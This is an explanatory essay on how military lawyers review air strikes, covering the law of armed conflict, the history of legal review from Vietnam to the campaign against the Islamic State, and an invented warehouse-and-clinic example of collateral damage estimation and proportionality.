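# Military lawyers in strike decisions and the automation of their legal review

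## The law a strike must meet and how lawyers came to check it

A targeting cell is the group of staff officers who pick out targets for a military commander, match each one with aircraft and weapons, and prepare the strike for approval. In an American air headquarters the planners are mostly experienced aviators. They work with intelligence officers, who supply the evidence of what a building is and who uses it, and targeting officers, who work out how many bombs of what kind will do the required damage. Since the Gulf War of 1990-91 a military lawyer has usually sat with them. The US armed forces call these lawyers judge advocates, or JAGs, and the general term for any country's forces is legal adviser. The lawyer advises the commander on whether a proposed strike would be lawful. The commander decides, although a lawyer's objection often carries more weight than ordinary advice. In Britain,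 a civil servant who advises on policy also sits on the board that clears planned British strikes, according to Westbury (2026) in *1923-2023*, a history of the Royal Air Force's legal branch.

For more than two decades, computers have helped with one part of this work, predicting civilian harm. What the lawyer's check involves determines how much more of it software could take over.

### The rules

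The lawyer applies the law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law or the law of war. Much of it is in treaties, especially the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their 1977 supplement, Additional Protocol I, which sets out detailed rules on attacks. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. American lawyers still treat parts of it as customary law, which binds every state whether or not it has joined the treaty. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Report to Congress on the Conduct of the Persian Gulf War* (1992) treated the protocol's basic rule on distinguishing civilians from fighters as customary law.

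That rule is distinction, which allows an attacker to aim only at fighters and military objectives. A pilot may bomb a barracks full of sleeping soldiers but not the block of flats across the road. The rule is harder to apply to things that soldiers and civilians share. The Baghdad bridges that coalition aircraft hit in 1991 carried civilian traffic as well as the fibre-optic cables that linked Saddam Hussein to his army in the south. The Pentagon held that such an object is open to attack if hitting it brings a military advantage, which it measured against the strategy of the whole war. Not every ally reads the rule so broadly. Westbury notes that the United States and Britain, which often fly together, disagree about "war-sustaining" objects, which keep an enemy's war effort going without contributing directly to the fighting.

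Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated." In 1991, for example, the American commander left alone two Iraqi fighters parked beside the ancient temple at Ur, because with no runway or servicing equipment nearby they were already out of action and destroying them was worth little against the risk to the temple. (The Pentagon maintained that he could lawfully have attacked, and presented the parking as a deliberate abuse of the temple. William Arkin, a former Greenpeace analyst, later pointed out that the temple lay inside the base's own perimeter wire.)

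Both sides of this scale are forecasts, and the treaty gives no common unit for comparing them and no number at which harm becomes excessive. People inside the system also get the rule wrong. In *Law and Military Interventions* (2001), Charles Dunlap, then a colonel and judge advocate in the US Air Force, describes a young targeting officer who worried in 1998 that bombing an Iraqi barracks at night, with the troops inside, would be disproportionate, although the rule weighs only civilian harm against the military gain. Dunlap found that others assumed a high forecast of civilian deaths makes a strike unlawful in itself, when it means only that the target must be valuable enough to justify them. The Pentagon's wording left still more room for judgment. It set the limit where civilian harm "clearly" outweighs the military gain, and it allowed commanders to weigh the two over a whole campaign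 as well as target by target. A lawyer who weighs the harm from bombing a power station against the gain from that strike alone may well reach a different answer from one who weighs it against the liberation of Kuwait.

The third rule, precautions, requires an attacker to verify the target and take feasible steps to spare civilians. In the Gulf War, aircrews over populated areas had orders to bring their bombs home or drop them on an alternate target if they could not positively identify the assigned one. What is feasible depends on the mission and the risk to the attacker's own forces, and precautions work only if the intelligence is good. On 13 February 1991 the coalition bombed the Al-Firdus bunker in Baghdad. The planners knew the bunker had barbed wire, camouflage and armed guards, and thought it was a command post. They did not know that civilians, apparently officers' families, were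 sheltering at night on the level above, and many of them died. The Pentagon still called the bunker a legitimate military target, because the legality of an attack depends on what the attacker knew or could reasonably have found out.

Unlike international law, rules of engagement are a government's own orders to its forces on when and how they may use force. The name seems to date from 1954, when American officers used it for a new instruction on intercepting Soviet aircraft. According to Westbury, the law settles whether a force *could* strike a target, and the rules of engagement add whether it *should*. Breaking the rules does not have the same consequences as breaking international law, but they restrict many forces more tightly than the law does.

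Military orders and policy can restrict strikes that the law allows. In December 1998 an Iraqi battery fired three missiles at American F-16s in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq. The law allowed the pilots to hit back in self-defence, but their standing orders required them to radio the task force commander first. That commander, Deptula (2023), recounts in *Airpower, Law and the Warfighter's Perspective* that he gave permission at once and then, with his judge advocate's help, rewrote the orders so that the officer leading the flight could decide. He also cites an example with more serious consequences from the later war against the Islamic State. American commanders, under White House direction, would accept no risk of civilian deaths, so the coalition left the group's oil distribution alone for nearly fifteen months. The law of armed conflict does not require commanders to eliminate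 that risk. A lawyer who objects to a strike may therefore mean that it would be a crime or that his government has chosen not to carry it out.

### The duty to have a lawyer

Article 82 of Additional Protocol I is the treaty basis for involving lawyers in these decisions. It obliges states to make legal advisers "available, when necessary, to advise military commanders at the appropriate level." The drafters did not define "necessary" or "appropriate", as the geographer Craig Jones points out in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Advice in Modern Aerial Warfare* (2021). His essay is based on interviews with more than 60 legal advisers, commanders and other military staff, mostly American and Israeli. Dunlap adds that "available" is just as open, since it could mean a lawyer beside the commander or a civilian in the capital reached by telephone. Article 82 does not require a lawyer to review each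 strike, and it leaves the commander free to ignore the advice.

The International Committee of the Red Cross regards the duty as customary law, which would bind states outside the protocol too. In the United States the duty has a firmer domestic basis. A standing instruction from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff requires the command's legal adviser to review all operation plans and rules of engagement. The instruction covers plans and policies, and it gave judge advocates the formal authority to enter the planning room. Dunlap wrote in 2001 that their work there was still rather ad hoc and depended a good deal on the personalities involved.

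### From Vietnam to the Gulf

For most of the twentieth century, military lawyers ran courts-martial and had little to do with fighting. The Royal Air Force held 219 courts-martial in the year before the Second World War and 3,800 in the war's last year. Howard Brundage, an American judge advocate of the period, remembered being "far down the line from the man who pulled the trigger."

Vietnam began in the same way. *Judge Advocates in Combat*, the official US Army history (Borch 2001), describes a few lawyers who went beyond their duties on their own initiative. One of them, Paul Durbin, left his house during an attempted coup in 1960 to watch the rebels, and ended up explaining to an American officer that advising a Vietnamese colonel did not include joining the colonel's rebellion. George Prugh helped persuade the South Vietnamese military to apply the Geneva rules to its prisoners. But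 the Army's legal corps as a whole still saw its job as courts-martial, claims and legal help for soldiers, and left bombing to others. According to Jones, the officers who chose air targets literally locked the lawyers out of the control rooms.

This changed after My Lai, where American troops killed more than 300 civilians in 1968. The Army's investigators listed poor training in the law of war among the causes. Colonel Robert Bridge recalled the political pressure that followed in a 1994 article in The Air Force Law Review. In 1972 Senator Kennedy asked on the Senate floor why the Air Force, unlike the Army and the Navy, had no manual of rules for its pilots. In 1974 the Defense Department set up its Law of War Program, which gave judge advocates the new task of making sure American operations complied with the law. The Air Force published its first manual in 1976 and put nearly all its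 people through training. Bridge admitted that many of them met the early lessons with apathy or worse because they did not like lawyers telling them how to do their jobs.

A second motive for the same change had less to do with restraint. Many who had served in Vietnam believed that the laws of war had restricted them too much and helped to lose the war. Judge advocates answered that most of the restrictions had been political, and that the law gives armies rights as well as duties. Jones describes them having to tell commanders that actions the commanders had assumed to be illegal were allowed. This led to "operational law", a field covering all the domestic, foreign and international law that bears on a military operation. Its early advocates presented it as a way to fight better. The invasion of Grenada in 1983 raised so many unfamiliar legal questions that Borch calls it a wake-up call,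 and from 1986 the Army reorganised its legal training around the new field. When American forces invaded Panama in 1989, the senior lawyer of the 82nd Airborne Division parachuted in with the lead elements of the assault command post. Britain had sent its first operational lawyers to the Falklands in 1982.

So lawyers began taking part in targeting decisions with two jobs, to keep the military from committing another massacre like My Lai and to show it how much the law allowed it to do. There has been some tension between the two jobs ever since.

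The Gulf War was the first real test of legal review in an air campaign. Lieutenant General Chuck Horner, who commanded the campaign, said afterwards that it was the first in which every target went before a military lawyer. Judge advocates checked targets at the headquarters in Florida and in the "Black Hole", the secretive planning cell in Riyadh. There is no reason to doubt Horner, but his claim doesn't establish how closely the lawyers examined each target. The daily order listing all missions could run past 300 pages and cover 2,000 to 3,000 flights. In an e-mail quoted in *The Law of Aerial Bombardment in the 1991 Gulf War* (2003), Horner said that after the first days his staff were building these orders "on the fly", without the up-to-date intelligence that six months of preparation had allowed for the opening strikes. The lawyers' review must have become less thorough as well.

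Two judge advocates, Harry Heintzelman and Edmund Bloom, gave a clearer example in The Air Force Law Review of what a lawyer in the building could do. Early one morning the Red Cross faxed from Geneva that a relief convoy would leave Iran for Baghdad in four hours. The judge advocate on duty traced the route on a map and checked it against the day's attack plan. He then worked out protective measures with the head of combat operations, got the air commander's approval, sent the order to every unit, and had the radar aircraft warn crews already in the air. All this took just over half an hour. He could not have done it if he had known only the treaties and not how the control centre worked.

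Outright refusals were rare. Deptula, the campaign's principal attack planner, remembers one. The planners wanted to knock down a statue of Saddam Hussein and a monument of crossed swords in central Baghdad, and a judge advocate at Tactical Air Command objected that these were historical monuments. Deptula was surprised that the lawyer had a copy of the plan. The reason the statue was spared is disputed. Horner, like Deptula, understood that it was the law, but Arkin suspected that commanders feared the propaganda value of a miss. A single refusal in a campaign of that size could mean that the planners proposed almost nothing unlawful, or that the lawyers seldom pressed a doubt. Dunlap favours the first explanation. He says planners are too well trained to propose anything plainly illegal, and lawyers spend their time on cases where the law is less clear.

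According to two accounts, an officer could also get rid of his legal reviewer because the two did not get on. Jones reports that a prominent Air Force planner had a lawyer removed from the targeting cell over a "clash of personalities". *The Law of Aerial Bombardment in the 1991 Gulf War* repeats a story from Arkin that may describe the same quarrel, in which the senior officer disliked his judge advocate so much that he never brought him to the Gulf. If this is one incident, the accounts disagree on whether the lawyer ever reached the cell.

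### Kosovo, Qatar and the shrinking clock

In 1999 NATO bombed Serbia for eleven weeks to force its troops out of Kosovo. Few of the allies brought military lawyers to the command centres. In Dunlap's experience, many contingents sent their legal questions to civilians in defence ministries hundreds or thousands of miles away, so officials in several capitals could be reviewing the same campaign at once. He thought this was slow, and worried that the facts a judgement depends on would get lost on the way.

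Kosovo also brought out the difference between deliberate and dynamic targeting, which has shaped legal review ever since. In deliberate targeting, a staff plans strikes in advance, with days or weeks to study the target. In dynamic targeting, the target is found or confirmed during operations, and there are only hours, minutes or seconds for review. Over Serbia, the Air Force was starting to push for strikes on mobile targets within ten minutes of finding them. *It Ain't No TV Show* (Dunlap, 2003) draws on an intelligence officer's recollections of that campaign. Fifty or sixty intelligence staff, as well as the pilots, might work on one such target. The lawyers were sometimes among the last to see it, and the centre cancelled some strikes over feared civilian harm after the fighters had already begun looking for the target. The officer thought the cancellations were probably right, but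 the wasted effort still made people angry. Dunlap proposed bringing the lawyer in at the start.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, this became the normal arrangement. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, ten American, two British and two Australian military lawyers worked in the air operations centre in Saudi Arabia, and that May the Air Force issued its first formal doctrine on legal support. Much of the air war in Afghanistan and Iraq over the next two decades ran from a similar centre at Al Udeid in Qatar, where American and other NATO lawyers staffed a legal desk around the clock. The base moved the judge advocates' sleeping quarters closer to the operations floor so that they could reach it within minutes of being woken at night. One adviser told Jones that he had given legal input on well over 1,000 targeting operations in Afghanistan alone.

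By then, however, most strikes were no longer the planned kind for which the Gulf War lawyers had developed their review. Jones warns that American figures are hard to split by type, but puts the dynamic share at about 85 per cent of targets in the campaign against the Islamic State that began in 2014. He also cites a Human Rights Watch investigation that found time-sensitive strikes tend to kill more civilians than planned ones. Careful review with a full file therefore covered a minority of targets in that war, probably those where strikes posed less risk to civilians.

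### Two early verdicts

Richard Betts, an American professor of security studies, thought the lawyers had already gone too far by 1999. Dunlap quotes Betts's *Foreign Affairs* review of a memoir by Wesley Clark, NATO's commander in the Kosovo war. Betts complained that "hyperlegalism" made the campaign resemble the quaint wars of an earlier age. He wrote that lawyers had constrained even the preparations for decisive combat and had in effect become NATO's "tactical commanders".

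Dunlap replied that commanders want lawyers for military reasons at least as much as humanitarian ones. A democracy at war needs public support, so its enemies try to win by making its forces look lawless, a tactic he called "lawfare". The appearance of a crime can be enough. After the pictures from Al-Firdus, coalition leaders put central Baghdad almost off limits to bombing, and images of burnt-out vehicles on the road out of Kuwait helped end the war early, though Dunlap thought neither attack had broken the law. Commanders who obey the law, and can show it, deny the enemy this tactic. He added that judge advocates spend much of their time persuading planners that the law restricts them less than they think.

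Dunlap was defending his own profession, and his examples show that pictures of dead civilians can badly damage a campaign, but not that a lawyer's review prevents the deaths. If Horner was right that a judge advocate looked at every target, one had looked at Al-Firdus too. Evidence from the operations centre weakens Betts's claim, because the lawyers he saw as tactical commanders were sometimes among the last to hear of a target. Still, a pilot whose strike a lawyer had just stopped may have felt that the lawyer was in command.

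Deptula's experience suggests that they were partly arguing about different things. In 1991, he says, no higher headquarters had to approve his targets, and he worked from his commander's guidance with a lawyer in the cell. Ten years later, directing the air war over Afghanistan, he could not drop a bomb without approval from Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the region. On the first night, 7 October 2001, he had aircraft waiting within reach of a building that the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, had just entered. The command's judge advocate pointed out that the strike would probably damage a neighbouring mud hut, and Central Command never gave its approval. Deptula says she did her job by reporting the fact, and that the general was wrong to give the hut more weight than the Taliban leadership. By his account, a commander's caution held him back, as did communications that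 let distant headquarters decide everything. Much of what Betts attributed to law may have been policy of this kind, which reached the pilots through the same channels and sometimes from the same lawyer.

Dunlap also expected Kosovo to prove the peak of international law's influence on American interventions, at least for a while, and thought the aftermath of September 11 would reduce that influence. Inside the targeting cell, however, it grew. Jones concluded from interviews in the decade before 2021 that law and rules of engagement were having an ever larger effect on commanders' decisions. A former Israeli military lawyer told him that a lawyer in an operational planning meeting was unheard of in the 1990s, and that now the army "cannot move without them."

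## How a planned target is reviewed

A lawyer reviewing a planned strike spends most of the time reading a file and questioning the people who compiled it. American joint doctrine on targeting, Joint Publication 3-60, divides targeting into six phases. A student guide from the Joint Chiefs of Staff lists them: the commander's objectives, developing and ranking targets, working out which weapons could do the job, the commander's decision, planning and carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Legal review has no phase of its own. The U.S. Air Force's *Integration of Legal Support in the Air Operations Center* places judge advocates throughout the headquarters, from the strategy staff, where they look for legal limits on a plan, to the staff who write the daily order assigning aircraft to targets. Paralegals help them find problems, but only a judge advocate may give a legal opinion.

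### The arms store and the clinic

This example and its numbers are invented. An armed group that has been firing rockets at a city keeps 300 rockets of the same type in a one-storey warehouse at the edge of a town. Only the group's fighters use the building. Nine days ago an informant reported that the rockets were there and that trucks would come for them at the end of this week. The newest satellite picture is 60 days old.

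A clinic stands next to the warehouse. Its nearest wall is 120 feet from the point where a bomb would land, and the building extends 100 feet straight back from that wall, with two floors of 5,000 square feet each. About 40 people are inside during the day and 5 at night, when only a nurse and a few patients remain. The planners can choose a large guided bomb, which would destroy all 300 rockets, or a small one, which would destroy about 200.

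### Is it a military objective, and how does the staff know?

In the second phase, intelligence staff build a file on the warehouse. Tony Montgomery's *Legal Perspective from the EUCOM Targeting Cell*, a chapter in *Legal and Ethical Lessons of NATO's Kosovo Campaign* (2002), describes what such a file held in the Kosovo war. Montgomery was deputy staff judge advocate at US European Command and the legal member of the group that reviewed all fixed targets. He could call up pictures of the target on a classified computer, along with a description of the building and its function, an analysis of the military gain from destroying it, possible harm to civilians nearby, and the target's history. Apart from the pictures, nearly all of this was other people's analysis. Montgomery thought the lawyer should identify the assumptions in it, such as those about the weather, the weapon, or whether anyone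 would be inside, and speak up when one went further than a reasonable person would.

The lawyer first asks whether the warehouse is a military objective. This is easy to answer, because rockets that the group is firing at a city clearly contribute to its military action, and destroying them would bring a definite advantage. Bridges and roads are harder. Harvey Dalton, who described the Pentagon's legal review in the same volume, recalled that planners had nominated a couple of two-lane wooden bridges over drainage ditches, which reviewers rejected because they had no military value. The German law professor Michael Bothe believed that plenty of others were approved, and that NATO treated bridges and railway lines as military objectives in general, without asking whether a particular one mattered to the Serbian forces. Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli scholar of the law of war, replied that a bridge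 nobody is using today may be vital to the enemy next month. That is true, but it would justify bombing nearly any bridge unless somebody has to explain what the enemy would use it for, and the lawyer is in a good position to insist on that explanation.

The lawyer next checks how the staff know what the building is, including where each fact came from and how old it is. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) requires "reasonable certainty" that the object of attack is a legitimate military target. The belief that the warehouse holds rockets depends on one informant, since a satellite picture may show trucks at the door but not what is inside. A careful lawyer would ask whether anything else supports the informant's account.

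Pictures that analysts use to predict civilian harm must be no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if nothing suggests that the area has changed. The extension is a little circular, because a staff without a recent picture has one less way of noticing a change.

### Who else is there?

The staff also compare the target with the no-strike list, a database of places that American forces may not attack. The most sensitive category includes embassies, places of worship, schools, refugee camps, dams and medical facilities, so the clinic should be on the list. A second category, which a command may add to its list, covers most other civilian places, such as homes, markets and power stations, as well as buildings whose purpose is unknown. A separate list covers restricted targets, which forces may lawfully attack but only within certain limits, for example without using a particular kind of weapon.

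The list protects the clinic, but not the warehouse next door, from being chosen as a target. The clinic could lose its protection if the armed group moved the rockets into the clinic's basement. The attacker would normally have to give a warning and wait to see if the group heeded it. The regional commander, or an officer the commander had designated, would then have to take the clinic off the list and record the date and the reason. The 2009 instruction lets forces skip the paperwork when they are taking fire from the building, or when intelligence confirms the hostile use and the strike cannot wait.

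Much of this depends on accurate records. Each entry needs exact coordinates for the building's centre and corners, and a street address is of little use. Aid organisations report their own locations, sometimes by fax or telephone, and the Defense Intelligence Agency checks that each building is what the entry claims. Commands must update their lists at least once a year. The Joint Chiefs of Staff encouraged them to generate the lists automatically by pulling every building with certain category codes from the intelligence database. Once a command has approved the codes and the process, the list counts as approved, and the command doesn't have to approve each entry.

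The collateral damage estimate, which predicts civilian harm from a given weapon on a given target, comes in the third phase, along with the proposed weapon. According to a course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026), the current edition of the method dates from July 2024, and new analysts qualify after five days of training. The 2009 edition sets out the arithmetic in full. Later editions changed some steps, but the 2015 edition kept the same five levels. At each of the first four levels, the analyst draws a danger zone and looks for civilians or protected buildings inside it. If there are none, the result is "low" and the analyst can usually stop. Otherwise, the result is "high" and the analyst goes on to the next level, where the zone is usually smaller and the restrictions on the pilot are tighter.

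Level 1 uses a single radius, measured from the edge of the target, that covers almost every conventional American weapon. The analyst also checks whether civilians use the target itself, and whether hitting it could release chemicals or cause a flood. If the result is low, the pilot can use nearly any bomb. In the example, the clinic is well inside the circle. Level 2 assumes a guided bomb, though not yet a particular one, and measures from the point of aim, but the clinic is still inside the circle.

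At Level 3 the analyst picks a specific warhead and fuze. The radius is now the distance at which someone standing in the open, in summer clothing, has less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious or fatal wound. The clinic is within that radius for both bombs. Level 4 assumes that civilians are indoors, where they are safer from flying metal and the main danger is the building collapsing on them. The bomb must have a delayed fuze, so that it goes off inside the warehouse or underground, and the analyst looks for the distance at which the blast would do less than 1 per cent structural damage. Planners can also shift the aim point or choose the direction of attack, since bombs tend to land long and throw most of their fragments forward. In the example, the Level 4 radius is 300 feet for the large bomb and 160 feet for the small one, and the clinic is within both.

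Level 5 therefore estimates how many people the strike would kill or injure:

casualties = (floor area ÷ 1,000) × share of the building inside the radius × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

Staff take the number of people from regional tables for each type of building, unless they have better intelligence. For the clinic, the tables give 4 people per 1,000 square feet by day and 0.5 at night. The casualty factor is 1 if any part of the building is in the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 if the building reaches only into the outer half.

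The large bomb's radius covers the whole clinic, and the near wall is in the inner half of the radius. The estimate is 40 casualties by day (10 × 1 × 4 × 1) and 5 at night. The small bomb's radius covers only 40 of the clinic's 100 feet, all in the outer half of the radius. The estimate is 4 casualties by day (10 × 0.4 × 4 × 0.25) and 0.5 at night, which the analyst rounds up to 1.

| Invented example | Rockets destroyed | Casualties by day | Casualties at night |
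|---|---|---|---|
| Large bomb | 300 | 40 | 5 |
| Small bomb | about 200 | 4 | 1 |

### Is the harm excessive, and could it be less?

This table doesn't answer the proportionality question, because the formula doesn't measure the military value of the strike. If the warehouse held a few crates of old rifles, the large bomb at night would still score 5. A lawyer could reasonably find 5 casualties excessive for the rifles but acceptable for 300 rockets about to be fired at a city.

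Montgomery saw people make this mistake in 1999, when the method had four tiers and the first was a circle extending 1,500 feet from the target's edge. The staff spent more time on the estimate than on any other part of the review. He suspected this was partly because they wanted an objective "number", however unscientific, to settle what was really a decision about value. A target's tier did not show whether destroying it would help to win the war. He added that bombing a target of no military use would waste resources, endanger aircrews and might break the law, even if it posed no risk to civilians.

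The casualty estimates are also less precise than they look. If the clinic's wall were 81 feet from the point of aim, the small bomb's daytime estimate would be 8. At 79 feet it would be 32, because the wall would be in the inner half of the radius, where the casualty factor is 1 instead of 0.25. The actual danger to the patients would not change that much over two feet. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that staff should never present the result as an expected casualty count, and described the method as one input to the commander's judgment. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) requires regional commanders to apply it when they weigh proportionality. The method is still useful, because a rough forecast made the same way every time is better than each headquarters guessing for itself.

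The lawyer still has to weigh the expected civilian casualties against the military value of destroying the rockets. Five casualties for 300 rockets at night is probably not excessive if the city is in real danger. Forty by day is much harder to defend, and two honest lawyers might disagree about it. They don't have to settle it, though, because the rule on precautions requires the attacker to do less harm where feasible, and here that is clearly possible. The trucks are not due until the end of the week, so the commander can wait for dark and destroy the same 300 rockets with an eighth of the estimated casualties. An attack at noon with the large bomb would be unlawful for that reason alone, even if 40 casualties were not excessive.

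The choice of bomb is less clear. At night, the small bomb would save an estimated four people from death or injury but leave about 100 rockets intact. If the group can fire those at the city the following week, a commander may decide that the small bomb is inadequate. The case for using the small bomb is stronger if another aircraft could return for the remaining rockets the next night. The lawyer has to know enough about aircraft and bombs to ask about such alternatives, because the file may contain only the planners' preferred option.

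### Do the rules of engagement allow it, and who must approve?

The last question is whether the government's own orders permit the strike. In the example, they allow attacks on rocket stores and set a casualty cut-off value of 10. Under the 2009 method, an estimate above the cut-off needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they had delegated it. The commander would therefore need Washington's approval to use the large bomb by day, but not at night. A target could also need higher approval for other reasons. If civilians also worked in the warehouse, the analyst would have to do a Level 5 estimate even with no other building nearby, and would normally count everyone inside as a civilian.

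A strike under the cut-off could still be illegal, for example if the estimate was 9 and the target was worthless, because the cut-off only determined who made the decision. Defense Daily reported that the Pentagon removed the cut-off from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights, told the publication that such a number meant commanders had to discuss how many civilian casualties they would accept. The Pentagon maintained that its estimates were already rigorous. Both have a point. A number can prompt that discussion, but a busy staff may also treat it as permission for anything below it.

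In the Kosovo war, for example, Dalton says European Command approved the great majority of targets, contrary to the idea that the President approved them all. The Pentagon reviewed targets in Belgrade, electric power and military industry targets, and any target with a high risk to civilians. Its intelligence staff separately assessed each one, and the legal counsel to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs reviewed it again. Perhaps ten targets every four or five days reached the President.

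The lawyer gives an answer before the commander decides. A favourable answer is usually worded "no legal objection", which leaves the approval to the commander. The lawyer can also object or attach conditions. For the warehouse, a sensible lawyer would object to the large bomb by day but have no legal objection to either bomb at night, on condition that the clinic is observed from an aircraft shortly before the strike and the crew holds off if there is a crowd outside. The Pentagon's reviewers in 1999 could also ask for more information or put a target on hold. A lawyer who doubts the informant would probably do one of these first.

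### Nearly 2,000 targets

Montgomery's review was much more hurried than the one above. He recorded his opinions on a shared spreadsheet, with a line for each target giving its identification, the risk to civilians, the reason for attacking it and his finding on the law of war. At first the groups passed their work along by e-mail, fax and telephone, each making changes and sending the target on or back. NATO had expected Serbia to give in quickly, and when it didn't, the demand for new targets rose. Montgomery and others worried that they were losing their ability to check targets properly. He also admits that the participants had no agreed view of why they were attacking particular targets. It is hard to see how a lawyer can weigh the military advantage of an attack when the planners haven't agreed on its purpose.

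The solution was a nightly online meeting, held over Microsoft's NetMeeting on a classified network. Officers across Europe and the United States looked at the same target on their screens and talked through headsets. They discussed each target's link to a military effect, which Montgomery calls the key to getting legal approval, and then the likely damage and casualties. They could now settle in one night a question that had taken a week. The lawyer also heard the intelligence and weapons officers answer for their own work, which isn't possible with an e-mail attachment.

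The reviewers went through nearly 2,000 fixed targets, and Montgomery insists that each had its own legal evaluation. If they had done all the work during the eleven weeks of bombing, they would have reviewed about 26 targets a day. Planning had begun the summer before, so the real pace was probably lower, but they still can't have spent long on most targets. Montgomery also writes that NATO attacked no illegal targets while the early process was in use. He was judging his own work, and Bothe, who looked at the same campaign, disagreed about the railways and bridges.

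### Where the review breaks

Some errors happen after the lawyer has finished. A clerk may type the wrong target number, or a squadron may run out of the small bomb and load the large one. To catch these errors, Montgomery compared the strike list for the next two days, line by line, with the approved targets and his own reviews. The work was dull and wasn't an official step in the process. Usually everything matched, but occasionally he found a target that nobody had yet approved at the right level, or a bomb that would do more damage than the approval allowed. The staff then hurried the approval through, changed the bomb or cancelled the strike.

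The estimate has other built-in flaws. The method assumes that the bomb works and lands where it should. It leaves out people whose presence nobody can predict, such as drivers and pedestrians. Its tables cover only hazards from the bomb: blast, fragments, thrown earth and collapsing walls. In the example, 300 exploding rockets might well be a greater danger to the clinic than either bomb, so the estimate of 5 is probably too low. The worksheet has no line for this danger, though a lawyer who knows about it can ask.

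The forecasts would improve if the military regularly compared them with what happened. For a long time it lacked the records to do so. Sewall (2016), in *Chasing Success*, describes a 2009 Air Force study that had to use data from Human Rights Watch because the armed forces had not systematically collected information on civilian deaths in Afghanistan. The analysts matched 25 incidents with 64 American airstrikes. Attacks on buildings were associated with a noticeably higher share of civilian casualties, presumably because nobody can see people under a roof. The sample was small, but the finding is a reason for caution about Level 5, where the number of people indoors often comes from a table. Defense Daily quotes an argument for recalibrating the method against real strikes, which could show that it overstates the harm in some cases and understates it in others.

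The most serious failures happen when the file is wrong about what the target is. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff noted that most incidents of collateral damage came from misidentified targets. The estimate can't catch this error, because it assumes the staff have the right building. The 2015 edition reworded the first question to make clear that identifying the target was not mainly the job of the analyst who does the estimate. It isn't mainly the lawyer's job either. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) brought to public attention a Pentagon manual on developing targets, which warns in bold type that a lack of care at this stage can do strategic damage to the United States and its allies.

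In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. According to the official account, the people who chose the building believed it had a military use and did not know it was the embassy. A lawyer who read the file would therefore have found a plausible military target. An accurate no-strike entry should have exposed the mistake. Bothe called it an error of fact, and saw reason to think that whoever selected the building had broken the duty to check it carefully.

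Facts can also be right when recorded but wrong by the time of the strike, a danger that came up again with the strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab. Suppose the invented clinic opened a maternity ward last month, and 20 people now sleep there. The large bomb's estimate at night should be 20, double the cut-off. But the satellite picture predates the ward and would not have shown it anyway, and the table still gives the density for a clinic nearly empty after dark. So the estimate is too low, even though the picture is within the 90-day limit and the arithmetic is correct. The lawyer can ask when somebody last checked who is in the building at night, but has to rely on the intelligence staff for the answer.

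## How a strike is reviewed in minutes or seconds

Suppose the trucks come to the invented warehouse two days early. At noon a drone crew watches fighters load 100 rockets onto one truck, which then pulls out onto the road. The file is not much help now because it gives the size of the clinic but nothing about the road. The strike can't wait for dark, because the truck will be among houses in about ten minutes. The lawyer still has to ask the same legal questions about the truck as about the warehouse, although the lack of time limits which precautions are feasible.

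### Deciding before the target appears

Commanders and lawyers can answer some of these questions before there is a target. They might agree, for example, that a crew may attack a vehicle if the crew has seen fighters load weapons onto it, has not lost sight of it since, and sees no civilians within a certain distance. When a vehicle appears, the officers on duty only have to decide whether it meets these criteria.

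They can also settle in advance who may approve which type of target. During the battle for Mosul, an Iraqi officer named Fadhil could approve strikes himself but needed further approval for bridges and other infrastructure, according to the Los Angeles Times (2017). US Army doctrine similarly reserves the lawyer's time for certain targets. *The Place of Judge Advocates on the Next Battlefield* (Lieber Institute, 2023), by the Army lawyers Nate Bankson and Michael Medici, quotes this doctrine. In the centre that coordinates a division's aircraft and artillery, the division's lawyer "may be involved" if a target is sensitive or the attack might cause collateral damage, and must always be easy to reach. By design, therefore, a target with no civilians nearby may never come before a lawyer.

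Some air defences can fire automatically at anything that meets preset criteria, without a decision at the time. According to Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence, Lawyers And Laws Of War*, Patriot missile batteries in automated mode killed three American and British pilots by mistake in 2003. Criteria written in advance can describe a kind of target, but they can't anticipate facts such as the presence of a bus behind a particular truck. A person or machine still has to get those facts right at the time.

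### The desk in Qatar and the paddles in Baghdad

*Lawyers provide operational advice to CAOC commanders*, by Kurle, an Air Force public affairs officer, describes how lawyers worked inside the air operations centre in Qatar during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The chief of the legal desk, Colonel James Bitzes, was on call day and night. The lawyers took a four-week course in air operations before they deployed and spent at least a week alongside the people they were replacing. They also prepared training material for aircrews and for the controllers who direct aircraft from the ground, so that both would know the rules before a target came up.

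Specialists can study the file on a planned target one after another. On the operations floor, they all worked on a target at once because the commander needed their answers within minutes. Bitzes maintained that nobody cut procedures short just because a target had appeared suddenly. One of his lawyers, Charles Musselman, added that live video and other technology gave everyone a better picture but also sped up the decision.

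They were talking to the Air Force's own publicity staff. Craig Jones heard a less tidy account from the lawyers interviewed for his Lieber Institute essay. They described themselves as "fact happy" about planned targets, meaning they trusted the intelligence, but often admitted serious gaps in what they knew about dynamic targets. Some had been woken at night by a pager or telephone and made split-second judgements with little information. In another essay from 2021, Jones adds that they had no real time for second opinions. One lawyer described himself as "the sole remaining impediment to a sentence of death". When time is this short, a commander wants the lawyer's conclusion first and may get nothing else.

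Interviews can't show how often this happened, and people who agree to talk about secret work may not be typical. But these lawyers had done the job, and admitting to gaps in their knowledge doesn't make them look good. The situation wasn't rare either, given Jones's figure of about 85 per cent for dynamic targets in the campaign against the Islamic State. Some dynamic targets leave the staff hours to review them, so not all of those reviews took seconds.

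Some reviews took seconds. Jones describes a special operations headquarters in Baghdad whose commander cleared many thousands of strikes against the Islamic State. Judge advocates, air controllers and others each had to approve a strike using set criteria, and each had a table tennis paddle, green on one side and red on the other. When every paddle showed green, the commander authorised the strike.

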